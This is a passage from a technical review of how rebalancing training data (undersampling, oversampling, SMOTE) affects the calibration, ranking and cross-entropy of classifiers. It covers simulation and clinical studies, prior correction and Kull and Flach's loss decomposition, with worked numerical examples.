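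The distortion shrinks as the number of real minority cases grows. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet, 2024) proved that SMOTE's output converges to the true minority distribution if the number of neighbours stays at the usual five. This happens because the synthetic points move closer to the real ones, so SMOTE comes to resemble plain copying. Near the edge of the minority distribution, SMOTE produces too few points, and using more neighbours makes this worse. *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) also finds faster convergence with fewer neighbours.

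Convergence can be very slow when there are many inputs. Xia and Klusowski derive upper bounds on the error of models trained after rebalancing. The bound for SMOTE contains an extra term, which the bound for random oversampling lacks, of order

n₁^(−1/d),

where n₁ is the number of real minority cases and d is the number of inputs. With 100 minority cases, this is 0.1 for two inputs and 0.79 for 20. The comparison is between upper bounds, so it gives a reason to expect SMOTE to do worse without proving that it will on any particular dataset.

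### Why prior correction failed after SMOTE

Liu applied prior correction to gradient boosting models trained after SMOTE. The mean calibration error went from 0.090 to 0.096, which was not statistically significant. On the census data, the error rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression, which learns a non-decreasing map from scores to probabilities on held-out data, reduced the mean error to 0.026, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.863 to 0.835 and required setting aside 30% of the training data.

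Liu hypothesises that SMOTE caused the failure by distorting the minority class. The distortion is real, but the models' close fit to the training data could also explain the failure. If balancing barely changed their outputs, subtracting the full offset would overcorrect. In the nearest-neighbour model, for example, oversampling left the output for cases with the signal at the correct 8.3%, and prior correction would reduce it to 0.09%.

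The census result fits this explanation, because SMOTE had hardly changed the calibration error and prior correction then more than doubled it. Liu reports the correction only for SMOTE with gradient boosting. Repeating the test after random oversampling would help separate the two causes, because copying examples does not distort the minority class. If the correction failed there too, synthetic points could not be the reason. Isotonic regression can work in either case because it estimates the error from data instead of assuming its size.

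### What undersampling loses

Undersampling satisfies the first assumption, but the discarded cases contained information. The loss is modest in the worked example. For a yes-or-no input, the standard error of the logistic coefficient is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four cell counts. With all 10,000 cases it is

√(1/90 + 1/10 + 1/990 + 1/8,910) = 0.335.

With the 200 cases left after undersampling it is

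√(1/90 + 1/10 + 1/10 + 1/90) = 0.471.

Discarding 98% of the data raises the standard error by only 41%, because the 10 positives without the signal were already the main source of uncertainty. Keeping four negatives per positive would give a standard error of 0.373, 11% above the full-data value.

The calibration slope here equals the true coefficient, 4.394, divided by the estimated one, so error in the estimate changes the slope. The slope is 4.394/4.865 = 0.90 if the estimate from the undersampled data is one standard error too high, and 1.12 if it is one standard error too low.

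With many inputs, the errors no longer cancel out on average. The model overfits by fitting chance patterns in each input, which spreads its predictions further apart without making them more informative. If the true log-odds have variance V within each class and estimation error adds variance N, the calibration slope is roughly V/(V + N). For example, with V = 1 and 20 independent inputs, each with a variance of 1, a sample of 100 positives and 9,900 negatives gives an N of about 20 × (1/100 + 1/9,900) = 0.20 and a slope of about 0.83. With 100 of each class, N is about 0.40 and the slope is about 0.71. Prior correction changes only the intercept, so it leaves these predictions too extreme.

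Theory links sample size to calibration, although no study cited here directly measures how undersampling affects the slope. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, showed that for linear classifiers on normally distributed inputs, calibration error falls as the number of training cases per input rises. Below a certain ratio, a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly even though they overlap in the population. With 100 inputs, undersampling from 10,000 cases to 200 would reduce the ratio from 100 to 2. In the paper's simulations, calibration was also worse when the minority class was rarer. Undersampling makes the minority class less rare but leaves fewer cases per input, so its net effect on calibration depends on the data. Xia and Klusowski find that the size of the reduced majority class determines the effective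 sample size after undersampling.

Even with adequate data, prior correction can be inaccurate for random forests. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, predicted wildfires in a region of Alberta where 0.06% of training cases were positive. They kept between 1% and 10% of the negatives, grew random forests to purity and applied prior correction. The highest predicted number of fires was more than 40% above the lowest, although the prediction should not have depended on the settings.

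Part of the reason is that prior correction magnifies small differences near 1. In a simulation that kept 3% of the negatives, the highest outputs from two forests were 0.984 and 0.952, which became 0.649 and 0.373 after correction. Single trees grown to purity also predicted too many positives in the simulations, by up to 23%, but in the wildfire data the direction of the error varied across settings. Phelps and colleagues therefore recommend methods that learn the correction from data. Still, keeping 1% of the negatives multiplies the odds by 100, so a 40% error after correction is far smaller than the error the correction removed.

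### Was sample size to blame at 70:1?

Undersampling left about 50 training cases in the yeast data. Liu attributes the jump in error from 0.008 to 0.395 mainly to this small sample size, because a control random forest trained on a balanced random subsample of the same size had nearly the same error, 0.397.

The control can't show this because its subsample had the same size and the same balanced class mix as the undersampled data, so both explanations predict the same result. A control with the natural mix is hardly possible at this size, since 50 cases would contain fewer than one positive on average.

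The change in class mix is enough to explain an error of 0.395 (39.5 percentage points), which is below Tasche's upper limit on average overprediction, here 48.6 points (50% minus 1.4%). Liu's calibration plot shows predictions far above the observed frequencies, and Liu writes that the model had learned the wrong prior.

Small samples probably made the error larger. A model trained on 50 cases separates the classes poorly, so its outputs for negatives stay closer to 0.5. But an equally uninformative model trained on the natural class mix would output about 1.4% for everyone and be well calibrated, so poor separation produces a large error here only when combined with the balanced prior.

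Prior correction would be a better test. If overprediction accounts for the whole error, the undersampled models' average output was about 0.41. Correcting an output of 0.41 for the change in class mix gives about 1.0%, close to the true prevalence. If most of the error remained after correcting every prediction, that would support Liu's explanation. The census data already show that undersampling can do harm without such a small sample, since calibration error rose from 0.022 to 0.123 with about 3,000 training cases left.

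## What experiments found about calibration and ranking

If rebalancing only shifts the log-odds, a model trained on balanced data should need ln(π/(1 − π)) added to its predicted log-odds on natural test data, where π is the natural proportion of positives. This correction is its calibration intercept. Its AUROC should match that of a model trained on the natural distribution. Experiments with logistic regression agree closely with both predictions, but results for more flexible models are mixed.

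### Logistic regression

Much of the later work builds on a study by Van den Goorbergh and colleagues. They simulated 24 scenarios, one for each combination of training set size (2,500 or 5,000 cases), number of inputs (3, 6, 12 or 24) and prevalence (30%, 10% or 1%). Each case's probability of being positive was a logistic function of its inputs, so logistic regression had the right form. In every scenario they generated 2,000 training sets and fitted models to each one, both unchanged and after undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. They tested the models on 100,000 new cases with the natural class mix.

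The table compares the formula with the calibration intercepts they measured in the simulations (medians) and in their data on ovarian tumours.

| Data | Positives in original training data | Formula | Measured after rebalancing | Measured without rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower | −0.05 to 0.03 |
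| Simulation | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| Ovarian tumours | 19.2% | −1.44 | −1.50 to −1.32 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

The simulation figures are upper limits, so they show only that the shift was roughly as large as the formula gives, or larger. The ovarian data allow a closer comparison with the formula, which gives −1.44. The intercept was −1.32 with SMOTE and −1.50 with undersampling, and both 95% confidence intervals, about 0.2 either way, include the formula's value.

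Rebalancing did not improve ranking. In the simulations, models trained on the original data never had a lower median AUROC than models trained on rebalanced data. Undersampling often reduced AUROC, especially when positives were rare, the training set was small or there were many inputs. In the ovarian data, AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with or without rebalancing.

Rebalancing can also distort the calibration slope, which the offset formula does not account for. On the ovarian data, ordinary logistic regression had a slope of 0.99 without rebalancing and 0.85 after undersampling, so its predictions became too extreme. In the simulations, SMOTE and to a lesser extent oversampling also gave slopes below 1. This happened even with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients to limit overfitting, although its median slopes were good after undersampling. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues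 chose the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, and this probably made the shrinkage too weak. After oversampling, copies of a held-out positive remain in the data used for fitting, so cross-validation underestimates the harm from overfitting.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also re-estimated the intercept on the original training data, which brought nearly all the median intercepts to between −0.07 and 0.03. The exception was ordinary logistic regression after undersampling with 24 inputs, 2,500 original cases and a prevalence of 1%. Undersampling left about 25 positives and 25 negatives, few enough for the model to separate the classes perfectly, and its coefficients then grew without limit.

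The overestimated risks would have affected treatment. Net benefit counts the patients whom a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects unnecessarily. At a treatment threshold of 30%, each unnecessary treatment subtracts 3/7 as much as a necessary one adds. The ovarian models trained on rebalanced data had negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, so treating nobody would have been better than following them.

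### More flexible models

*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to other algorithms. It shares two authors with the earlier study, so it is not a fully independent replication. It simulated 18 scenarios with a prevalence of 50%, 20% or 2%, 8 or 16 inputs, and training sets half, equal to or twice the recommended minimum size. It compared logistic regression with random forests, XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting) and support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. It also included RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, which undersample the majority class internally.

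Models trained on the original data had equal or better calibration in every scenario. RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble rebalance the classes during training, so their results on data without prior resampling are a further check on the offset formula. At a prevalence of 20%, the formula gives an intercept of −1.39, and their median intercepts were −1.27 and −1.3.

The effect on ranking depended on the algorithm. The next table gives the median AUROC at 2% prevalence with eight inputs and 1,797 training cases, about 36 of them positive.

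| Algorithm | No rebalancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The support vector machine improved by 0.13 after undersampling, which the offset cannot explain, but it only matched logistic regression trained without rebalancing. The random forest also improved but did not overtake logistic regression, and XGBoost ranked cases worse after every treatment.

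Models with a better AUROC did not always produce usable probabilities. After oversampling, the support vector machine had a calibration slope of 0.14, so its predicted log-odds were about seven times too spread out. With undersampling, its slope was 0.96. Carriero and colleagues reported that recalibration often failed to correct the miscalibration, but their method adjusted only the intercept, not the slope, so a method that adjusts both might still work. Even after intercept correction, undersampling sometimes gave the support vector machine and the random forest slightly better calibration than training on the original data did.

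They then predicted death within 90 days of admission to intensive care, using 976 patients for training and 33,122 for testing. About 17% of patients died. Every model trained on rebalanced data overestimated the risk, and rebalancing worsened ranking for every algorithm except the support vector machine, which ranked patients slightly better. The random forest trained on the original data ranked patients best.

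Random forests often stayed well calibrated after oversampling in the simulations, but they overestimated risk in the hospital data. The simulation result is what one would expect if duplicate examples have little effect on trees that fit their training data closely. Carriero and colleagues did not explain the difference, so a developer cannot assume that oversampling will leave a random forest unaffected.

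### Ten clinical datasets

*Tipping the Balance* tested 15 combinations of model and inputs on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. The researchers invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the class mix of the training data. Using published models makes the study a better guide to practice than a simulation, but it also means the models differ in ways the study did not control.

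The table sets the calibration intercepts for nine of the datasets against ln(π/(1 − π)), calculated from the class shares that the study lists.

| Outcome and model | Positives | Formula | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
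| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.67 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Sepsis survival, gradient boosting | 92.6% | 2.53 | −0.46 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
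| Weekly hypoglycaemia, XGBoost | 9.6% | −2.24 | −0.12 | −1.02 | −1.00 | −0.88 |
| Cardiovascular death, logistic regression | 2.7% | −3.58 | −3.30 | −3.66 | −3.29 | −3.18 |

For coronary disease, all three rebalanced models are within 0.04 of the value the formula gives. The neural network for self-reported diabetes is almost as close after undersampling, but SMOTE shifted it less.

The sepsis row has the opposite sign because the study treats survival as the positive class, and 92.6% of patients survived. Balancing the data reduces that share to 50%, so the model underestimates patients' chances of survival and the correction raises its estimates.

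With gradient boosting, the effect of oversampling by copying cases depends on how closely the model can fit individual cases. The sepsis model has only three inputs (age, sex and number of sepsis episodes) for 110,204 hospital admissions, so many patients who lived must have the same values as patients who died. The model cannot tell them apart, and oversampling produces the full shift. The model for death within 48 hours uses vital signs, laboratory results and treatment data, which let it fit individual cases much more closely. Undersampling still shifted its intercept to −3.16, but oversampling shifted it only to −0.91.

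SMOTE had an even smaller effect on the 48-hour model and only about half the expected effect on XGBoost for undiagnosed diabetes. Flexible models may learn to recognise synthetic cases, for example because interpolation can produce values that no real patient has. They could then give high probabilities to the synthetic positives without raising their predictions for real patients as much.

### Results that do not fit the formula

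The logistic regression for cardiovascular death has a calibration intercept of −3.30 on the original data, compared with near 0 for a well-calibrated model. Its Brier score is 0.201, while assigning every patient a risk of 2.7% would score about 0.026. The model therefore greatly overestimated risk before the study rebalanced the classes.

The most likely explanation is that the original training procedure already used balanced class weights. The researchers changed only the training data, so they would have kept that setting. Balanced class weights have no effect on data that are already balanced, which would also explain why oversampling gave almost the same intercept (−3.29) and Brier score (0.197). If so, the row compares two ways of rebalancing and includes no model trained without it.

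For weekly hypoglycaemia, the formula gives an intercept of −2.24 at the stated prevalence of 9.6%, but the XGBoost intercepts after rebalancing are close to −1. The model trained on the original data looks well calibrated, with an intercept of −0.12 and a slope of 0.96, yet its Brier score of 0.138 is worse than the 0.087 that a constant prediction of 9.6% would achieve. These figures are hard to reconcile unless positives were more common in the test data than stated. A prevalence of about 27% would give an intercept of −1 and make the Brier score plausible.

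The sepsis model's intercept of −0.46 on the original data is probably a result of estimating the intercept and slope together instead of fixing the slope at 1. When they are estimated together, a model whose predictions are correct on average can still have a nonzero intercept. With a slope of 1.19 and average log-odds of about 2.53, the intercept would be (1 − 1.19) × 2.53 = −0.48. This effect is smaller after balancing because the predicted log-odds are closer to 0.

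It probably also accounts for the dataset missing from the table, a random forest that predicts low blood sugar in intensive care. On the original data, where 1.85% of measurements were low, the forest had an intercept of −2.73 and a slope of only 0.11. With a slope that close to 0, the intercept mostly reflects the prevalence and is a poor measure of whether predictions are too high.

Undersampling raised that forest's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, the only increase in the study's 45 comparisons between a rebalanced model and its original. The median changes in AUROC were between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method, but some losses were large. For undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE reduced the AUROC of AutoGluon, which automatically builds and combines models, from 0.84 to 0.73.

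### Evidence in favour of rebalancing

Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, reported more favourable results for SMOTE in a study of 45 tasks with between 1.5 and 178 negatives per positive. Musayev compared F1 at the usual threshold of 0.5 with F1 at a threshold chosen on separate validation data, with and without SMOTE. Tuning the threshold alone raised F1 by 0.059 on average, and SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised it by 0.076.

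The additional gain came entirely from neural networks.

| Model | Gain in F1 from tuned threshold | Gain in F1 from SMOTE and tuned threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 | 0.135 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 | −0.009 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 | −0.021 |
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 | −0.039 |

For the other three model types, threshold tuning worked better without SMOTE. The median gain across all tasks and models was 0.026 with or without SMOTE.

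SMOTE may have helped the neural networks because of how their training ended. Musayev used early stopping in scikit-learn, which by default holds out some training data and stops when accuracy on them no longer improves. When positives are rare, a network that labels everything negative already has high accuracy, so training can end before the network learns to detect them. SMOTE removes that problem by balancing the held-out data too. Musayev did not test this explanation, and a different stopping rule might have produced a similar gain without SMOTE.

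The choice of tasks also limits what one can conclude from the average, because 30 of the 45 were synthetic and the other 15 came from only three sources: handwritten digits, breast cancer and wine. F1 depends on the threshold, so it can increase without the model ranking cases any better.

Musayev's separate experiment on card fraud did measure ranking. SMOTE raised the AUROC of gradient boosting from 0.791 to 0.972, but logistic regression and a random forest each had an AUROC of 0.973 without rebalancing. As with the support vector machine in Carriero and colleagues' simulations, rebalancing greatly improved a model that had performed badly, but a simpler model did as well without it.

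SMOTE's effect on AUROC also depended on the model in larger comparisons. Intharah and colleagues describe a benchmark by Kovács that covered 104 datasets. On average, SMOTE raised AUROC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for single decision trees. The benchmark included no strong tree ensembles. Intharah and colleagues ran their own comparison with random forests and gradient boosting and found no significant difference in AUROC between SMOTE and no resampling.

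### Choosing a class mix when data are limited

Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, studied which class mix is best when a developer can obtain only a fixed number of training cases. They trained C4.5 decision trees on 26 datasets. For each dataset, they kept the size of the training set constant and varied the share of minority cases from 2% to 95%. They corrected the trees' probabilities for the change in class mix and tested the trees on the natural distribution.

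The best class mix for training depended on the metric. On the census data, where 23.9% of cases are positive, the error rate was lowest (16.85%) with 10% positives in training and rose to 20.05% with balanced classes. AUROC was 0.839 with the natural mix, 0.851 with balanced classes and 0.861 with 80% positives. A balanced mix was among the best choices for AUROC in 19 of the 26 datasets, but it was not among the best for error rate in any of the 12 most imbalanced datasets.

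Rebalancing sometimes improved ranking substantially. In a task of recognising the letter A, which made up 3.9% of the data, AUROC rose from 0.772 with the natural mix to 0.954 with 80% positives. The training set had only about 585 cases, so the natural mix contained about 23 examples of the letter and the 80% mix about 470.

In Weiss and Provost's experiment, a higher share of positives meant more real positives, whereas rebalancing an existing dataset adds none. Their results are therefore good evidence for collecting extra positives when each case is expensive, as King and Zeng recommended for studies of war, but weak evidence for discarding negatives that are already available. Weiss and Provost also found that larger training sets always improved performance at a given class mix, and that the mix seemed to matter less as the training set grew.

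The experiment also supports correcting the probabilities afterwards. With balanced training data, trees with corrected estimates had an error rate 10.6% lower, in relative terms, than trees with uncorrected ones. The correction raised the error rate on only one of the 26 datasets.

### When better ranking justifies a correction

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues concluded that rebalancing followed by recalibration is worthwhile only if rebalancing improves discrimination. The experiments give little reason to expect that for logistic regression trained on all the available data. Rebalancing may improve a support vector machine, a single decision tree or a poorly fitted ensemble, but the relevant comparison is with the best model trained on the original data. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations, undersampling improved the support vector machine's discrimination by 0.13, but the result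 was no better than logistic regression trained on the original data.

Recalibration can erase the AUROC gain from resampling. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, SMOTE raised the average AUROC of tree ensembles from 0.850 to 0.867, but it fell to 0.848 after Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to held-out scores. Subtracting a known offset needs no extra data, but it works only if rebalancing shifted the model's scores by the full offset. In the clinical data, undersampling comes closest to meeting that condition.

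Rebalancing is easiest to justify when using every negative would take too many resources. With millions of negatives and thousands of positives, discarding most of the negatives may hardly affect ranking, and the resources saved could go toward a better model or more positives.

AUROC can also rise while performance on the highest-scoring cases gets worse. Undersampling raised the intensive-care forest's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered the area under its precision-recall curve, which depends more on those cases, from 0.22 to 0.19. The forest ranked cases better overall but probably had more false alarms near the top of the list. A hospital that can respond only to the most urgent alerts might therefore be better off with the original model, even if recalibration fully corrected the new one's probabilities.

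## What happens to cross-entropy on the original class mix

Training on balanced classes adds an offset to a model's log-odds. This offset leaves AUROC unchanged, but it can greatly increase cross-entropy on the original class mix. In the worked example, the model trained on balanced data has almost six times the loss of a model that always predicts 1%.

### Loss on positives and loss on negatives

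Let L₁ be a model's mean loss on positive cases and L₀ its mean loss on negative cases. On a dataset with prevalence π, its cross-entropy is

π L₁ + (1 − π) L₀.

Under prior shift, a given model's mean loss on positives (L₁) and mean loss on negatives (L₀) stay the same, and only the proportion of each class in the overall average changes. For example, a model with L₁ = 2 and L₀ = 0.1 has a loss of 1.05 on balanced data and 0.119 when 1% of examples are positive.

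Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, write cross-entropy and the Brier score in this form so that the class shares can be set as parameters. If the test data have a different class mix from the population where the model will be used, a developer can put that population's expected shares into the formula instead of the test data's.

### The loss of a constant prediction

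A loss means little without a reference for the same class mix. The usual reference is a model that ignores its inputs and gives every case the same probability. The best such probability is the prevalence, and the resulting loss is

−π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π),

which is the entropy of the class shares. It is 0.693 on balanced data and 0.056 at a prevalence of 1%. A developer who sees the loss fall from 0.325 on balanced data to 0.056 on natural data might therefore be comparing a useful model with no model at all.

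The table shows the worked example at five prevalences, with prior correction adjusting the model to the prevalence in each row.

| Prevalence | Constant prediction | Balanced model, uncorrected | Balanced model, corrected | Corrected loss divided by constant loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.611 | 0.325 | 0.295 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.179 | 0.55 |
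| 1% | 0.056 | 0.325 | 0.039 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 0.0079 | 0.325 | 0.0062 | 0.78 |

On balanced data, the uncorrected model's loss is less than half that of a constant prediction. The two have the same loss at 10% prevalence, and the model's loss is much higher at lower prevalences.

Ferrer and Ramos divide a model's cross-entropy by that of the constant prediction, so a ratio above 1 means the model's probabilities are worse than the constant. *Kunlun* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, calls the same ratio normalised entropy and presents it as a way to compare datasets with different click rates. The last column shows a limit to such comparisons. The ratio rises from 0.47 to 0.78 as positives become rarer, even though the signal separates the classes equally well in every row and the corrected model makes the best possible use of it.

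In *Beyond Parents?* (2025), a study predicting who completes university, 38.4% of students finished a degree. Predicting that rate for every student gave a cross-entropy of 0.666, and the best model reduced it by 14%, to 0.570. If only 1% of students had finished, a loss of 0.570 would be about ten times the loss from predicting 1% for everyone.

A model can rank cases well and still have a ratio above 1. Ferrer and Ramos tested a speaker verification system, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, on data where the rarer class made up about 2% of cases. Its cross-entropy was 1.97 times the constant's. After they recalibrated its outputs, the ratio fell to 0.008, so the system had already separated the classes almost perfectly. Before recalibration, its error rate was nearly four times that of always choosing the common class, so most of its errors must have been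 common-class cases assigned to the rare class. Training on balanced classes also produces errors in this direction, but Ferrer and Ramos do not say what caused them here.

### The loss in the worked example

The balanced model's loss is 0.105 when the signal points to the true class and 2.303 when it points to the other one. The signal is right for 90% of positives, so their mean loss is

L₁ = 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325.

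It is right for 90% of negatives too, so L₀ is also 0.325. The two means are equal because the example is symmetric, so the loss is 0.325 at every prevalence. If the signal appeared in 95% of positives and 20% of negatives, a model fitted to balanced data would have an L₁ of 0.323 and an L₀ of 0.398. Its loss would be 0.361 on balanced data and 0.398 at 1% prevalence.

Prior correction changes the outputs to 0.083 and 0.0011. The next table compares the losses by class.

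| | Mean loss on positives | Mean loss on negatives | Loss at 1% prevalence | Brier score at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction of 1% | 4.605 | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.0099 |
| Balanced model, uncorrected | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| Balanced model, corrected | 2.916 | 0.0097 | 0.039 | 0.0092 |

Correction makes the loss on positives about nine times higher. Overall loss on natural data still falls, because there are 99 negatives for every positive and the loss on each negative falls by 0.315 on average. On balanced data, the model corrected for 1% prevalence would have a loss of 1.463, more than twice that of a constant prediction of 0.5. If the true prevalence were above about 11%, the uncorrected model would have the lower loss.

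The three models rank in the same order on the Brier score, but the corrected model's advantage over the constant looks much smaller. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes skill scores, which give the fraction of the constant prediction's loss that a classifier removes. For the ordinary losses, the corrected model's skill is 31% for cross-entropy and 7% for the Brier score. The two figures differ partly because the Brier score gives less weight to differences between very small probabilities, such as 0.01 and 0.0011, and most natural cases fall in that range.

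Anyone estimating natural performance from a balanced test set has to choose between evaluating the model as it stands and evaluating it after prior correction. Suppose the test set has 100 positives and 100 negatives, and the natural prevalence is 1%. Weighting each positive by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each negative by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 gives a loss of 0.325 for the model as it stands. Applying prior correction to the outputs before using the same weights gives 0.039. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach for accuracy and net benefit, adjusting both the weights and the scores to the new prevalence. Its result describes a corrected model, so it is too optimistic if the clinic will use the original outputs.

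### Excess loss as a divergence

Let q be the natural probability that a case with a given input is positive, and let p be the model's output for that input. Subtracting the lowest possible average loss for these cases, reached at p = q, from the actual one leaves

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The excess loss on a single case is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the class probabilities under the original mix to the predicted ones. It is 0 when they are equal and positive otherwise. A model's overall excess loss is the average of this divergence over all cases in the original distribution.

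| | Signal present | Signal absent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of natural cases | 10.8% | 89.2% |
| Natural probability, q | 0.083 | 0.0011 |
| Balanced model's output, p | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| KL divergence | 1.833 | 0.099 |
| Contribution to excess loss | 0.198 | 0.088 |

The contributions add up to 0.286, the difference between 0.325 and 0.039. Cases with the signal make up about a ninth of the population but account for 69% of the excess.

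Using the signal with correct probabilities reduces the loss by 0.017, from 0.056 for a constant prediction to 0.039. The offset from training on the wrong class mix adds 0.286, about 17 times as much.

### Kull and Flach's four parts

A model's excess loss can have several causes, and correcting for prevalence removes only one of them. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, split the total loss into four parts:

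- Adjustment loss arises when the average prediction differs from the share of positives.
- Post-adjustment calibration loss is the miscalibration that remains once the averages match, such as predictions that are too extreme.
- Grouping loss arises when the model gives the same output to cases with different true probabilities.
- Irreducible loss would remain even if every output were the true probability for that input.

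Kull and Flach separate the first two parts of cross-entropy using multiplicative adjustment, which multiplies each class's probability by a constant weight and rescales the results to add up to 1. They choose the weights so that the average prediction matches the class shares. With two classes, the adjustment adds the same number to every case's log-odds.

In the worked example, the balanced model's average prediction on natural data is 0.186, while the share of positives is 0.01. Adding −4.595 to the log-odds brings the average to exactly 0.01, so multiplicative adjustment and prior correction give the same result. Both outputs are then correct, so the entire excess cross-entropy of 0.286 is adjustment loss.

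Kull and Flach's example shows the other parts. It has eight cases, five of them positive. Two cases are certain to be positive, and the other six each have a true probability of 0.5. The model predicts a probability of 0.9 for the two certain cases and two of the uncertain ones, and 0.3 for the remaining four.

| Part of the cross-entropy | Worked example | Kull and Flach's example |
|---|---|---|
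| Adjustment | 0.286 | 0.002 |
| Post-adjustment calibration | 0 | 0.088 |
| Grouping | 0 | 0.108 |
| Irreducible | 0.039 | 0.520 |
| Total | 0.325 | 0.717 |

The parts in the last column add up to 0.718 because of rounding. The average prediction in that example is 0.6 and the share of positives is 0.625, so there is almost nothing to adjust. The grouping loss comes from predicting 0.9 for both certain and uncertain cases. Recalibration can't remove it, because cases with the same output would still share the same output afterwards.

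Real models trained on balanced data usually fall between these two examples. Undersampling can make predictions too extreme as well as too high, as it did in the ovarian tumour data. Adjustment corrects only their average level. A developer can calculate adjustment loss from the predictions and the class shares, without knowing which cases are positive. Separating grouping loss from irreducible loss is much harder because it requires the true probabilities.

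### Matching the average prediction to the class share

Kull and Flach proved that multiplicative adjustment always reduces cross-entropy if the class shares are known exactly and the model's average predicted probabilities do not already match them. Additive adjustment, which adds the same number to every predicted probability for a given class, does the same for the Brier score. Each method can increase the loss that the other reduces.

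*Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) extends the guarantee to every proper loss. Its method replaces the original predictions with the closest set that has the correct average, measured by the loss's own divergence. Because the true labels also have the correct average, the paper shows that this brings the predictions nearer to the labels, whatever those labels are. The guarantee therefore doesn't require prior shift. For cross-entropy, the method is the same as multiplicative adjustment.

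The worked example shows why the correction method has to match the loss. Additive adjustment subtracts 0.176 from both outputs, which gives 0.724 with the signal and −0.076 without it. The Brier score falls from 0.090 to 0.059, still about six times the constant's, and the negative output is not a probability. Heiser and colleagues' bounded version keeps every output between 0 and 1, giving 0.093 with the signal and 0 without it. Its Brier score is 0.0093, almost as low as with prior correction. But 10 of the 100 positives lack the signal, so their predicted probability is 0 and the cross-entropy is infinite.

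In practice, developers know the class shares only approximately. Heiser and colleagues tested how methods perform under this uncertainty in 17,527 adjustment tasks, using 590 sets of predictions and class shares that were wrong by up to 8 percentage points. They sorted the tasks into 15 groups by the amount of shift and the size of the error in the class shares. Their method reduced cross-entropy more on average than prior correction in 13 of the groups and reduced the Brier score more in all 15. However, three of their four ways of changing the data violated the prior-shift assumption behind prior correction, so the comparison provides little evidence about which method is better after random undersampling, where that assumption holds.

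An error of one percentage point in the assumed prevalence is also large when only 1% of cases are positive, but it adds fairly little to the loss in the worked example. Correcting for a prevalence of 2% gives a loss of 0.042, and correcting for 0.5% gives 0.041, compared with 0.039 for the true prevalence and 0.056 for the constant prediction. For cases where the prevalence could lie anywhere within a known range, Flores and colleagues propose a modified cross-entropy that averages performance over prevalence values in that range, evenly spaced in log-odds.

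Subtracting a fixed offset also overcorrects a flexible model's predictions when oversampling or class weights have barely changed them. Multiplicative adjustment avoids this because it changes the predictions only as much as needed to match the averages on the new data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) applies a related idea to problems with many classes, replacing the training class shares in the correction with the model's average predictions on the training data.

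Changing the intercept can make a model's average predicted probability correct without making the model calibrated, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) note in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*. They call a correct average "global balance". In their version of the decomposition, recalibration can reduce miscalibration but not the other two parts, which are the information lost between the inputs and the score and the uncertainty that remains given the inputs.

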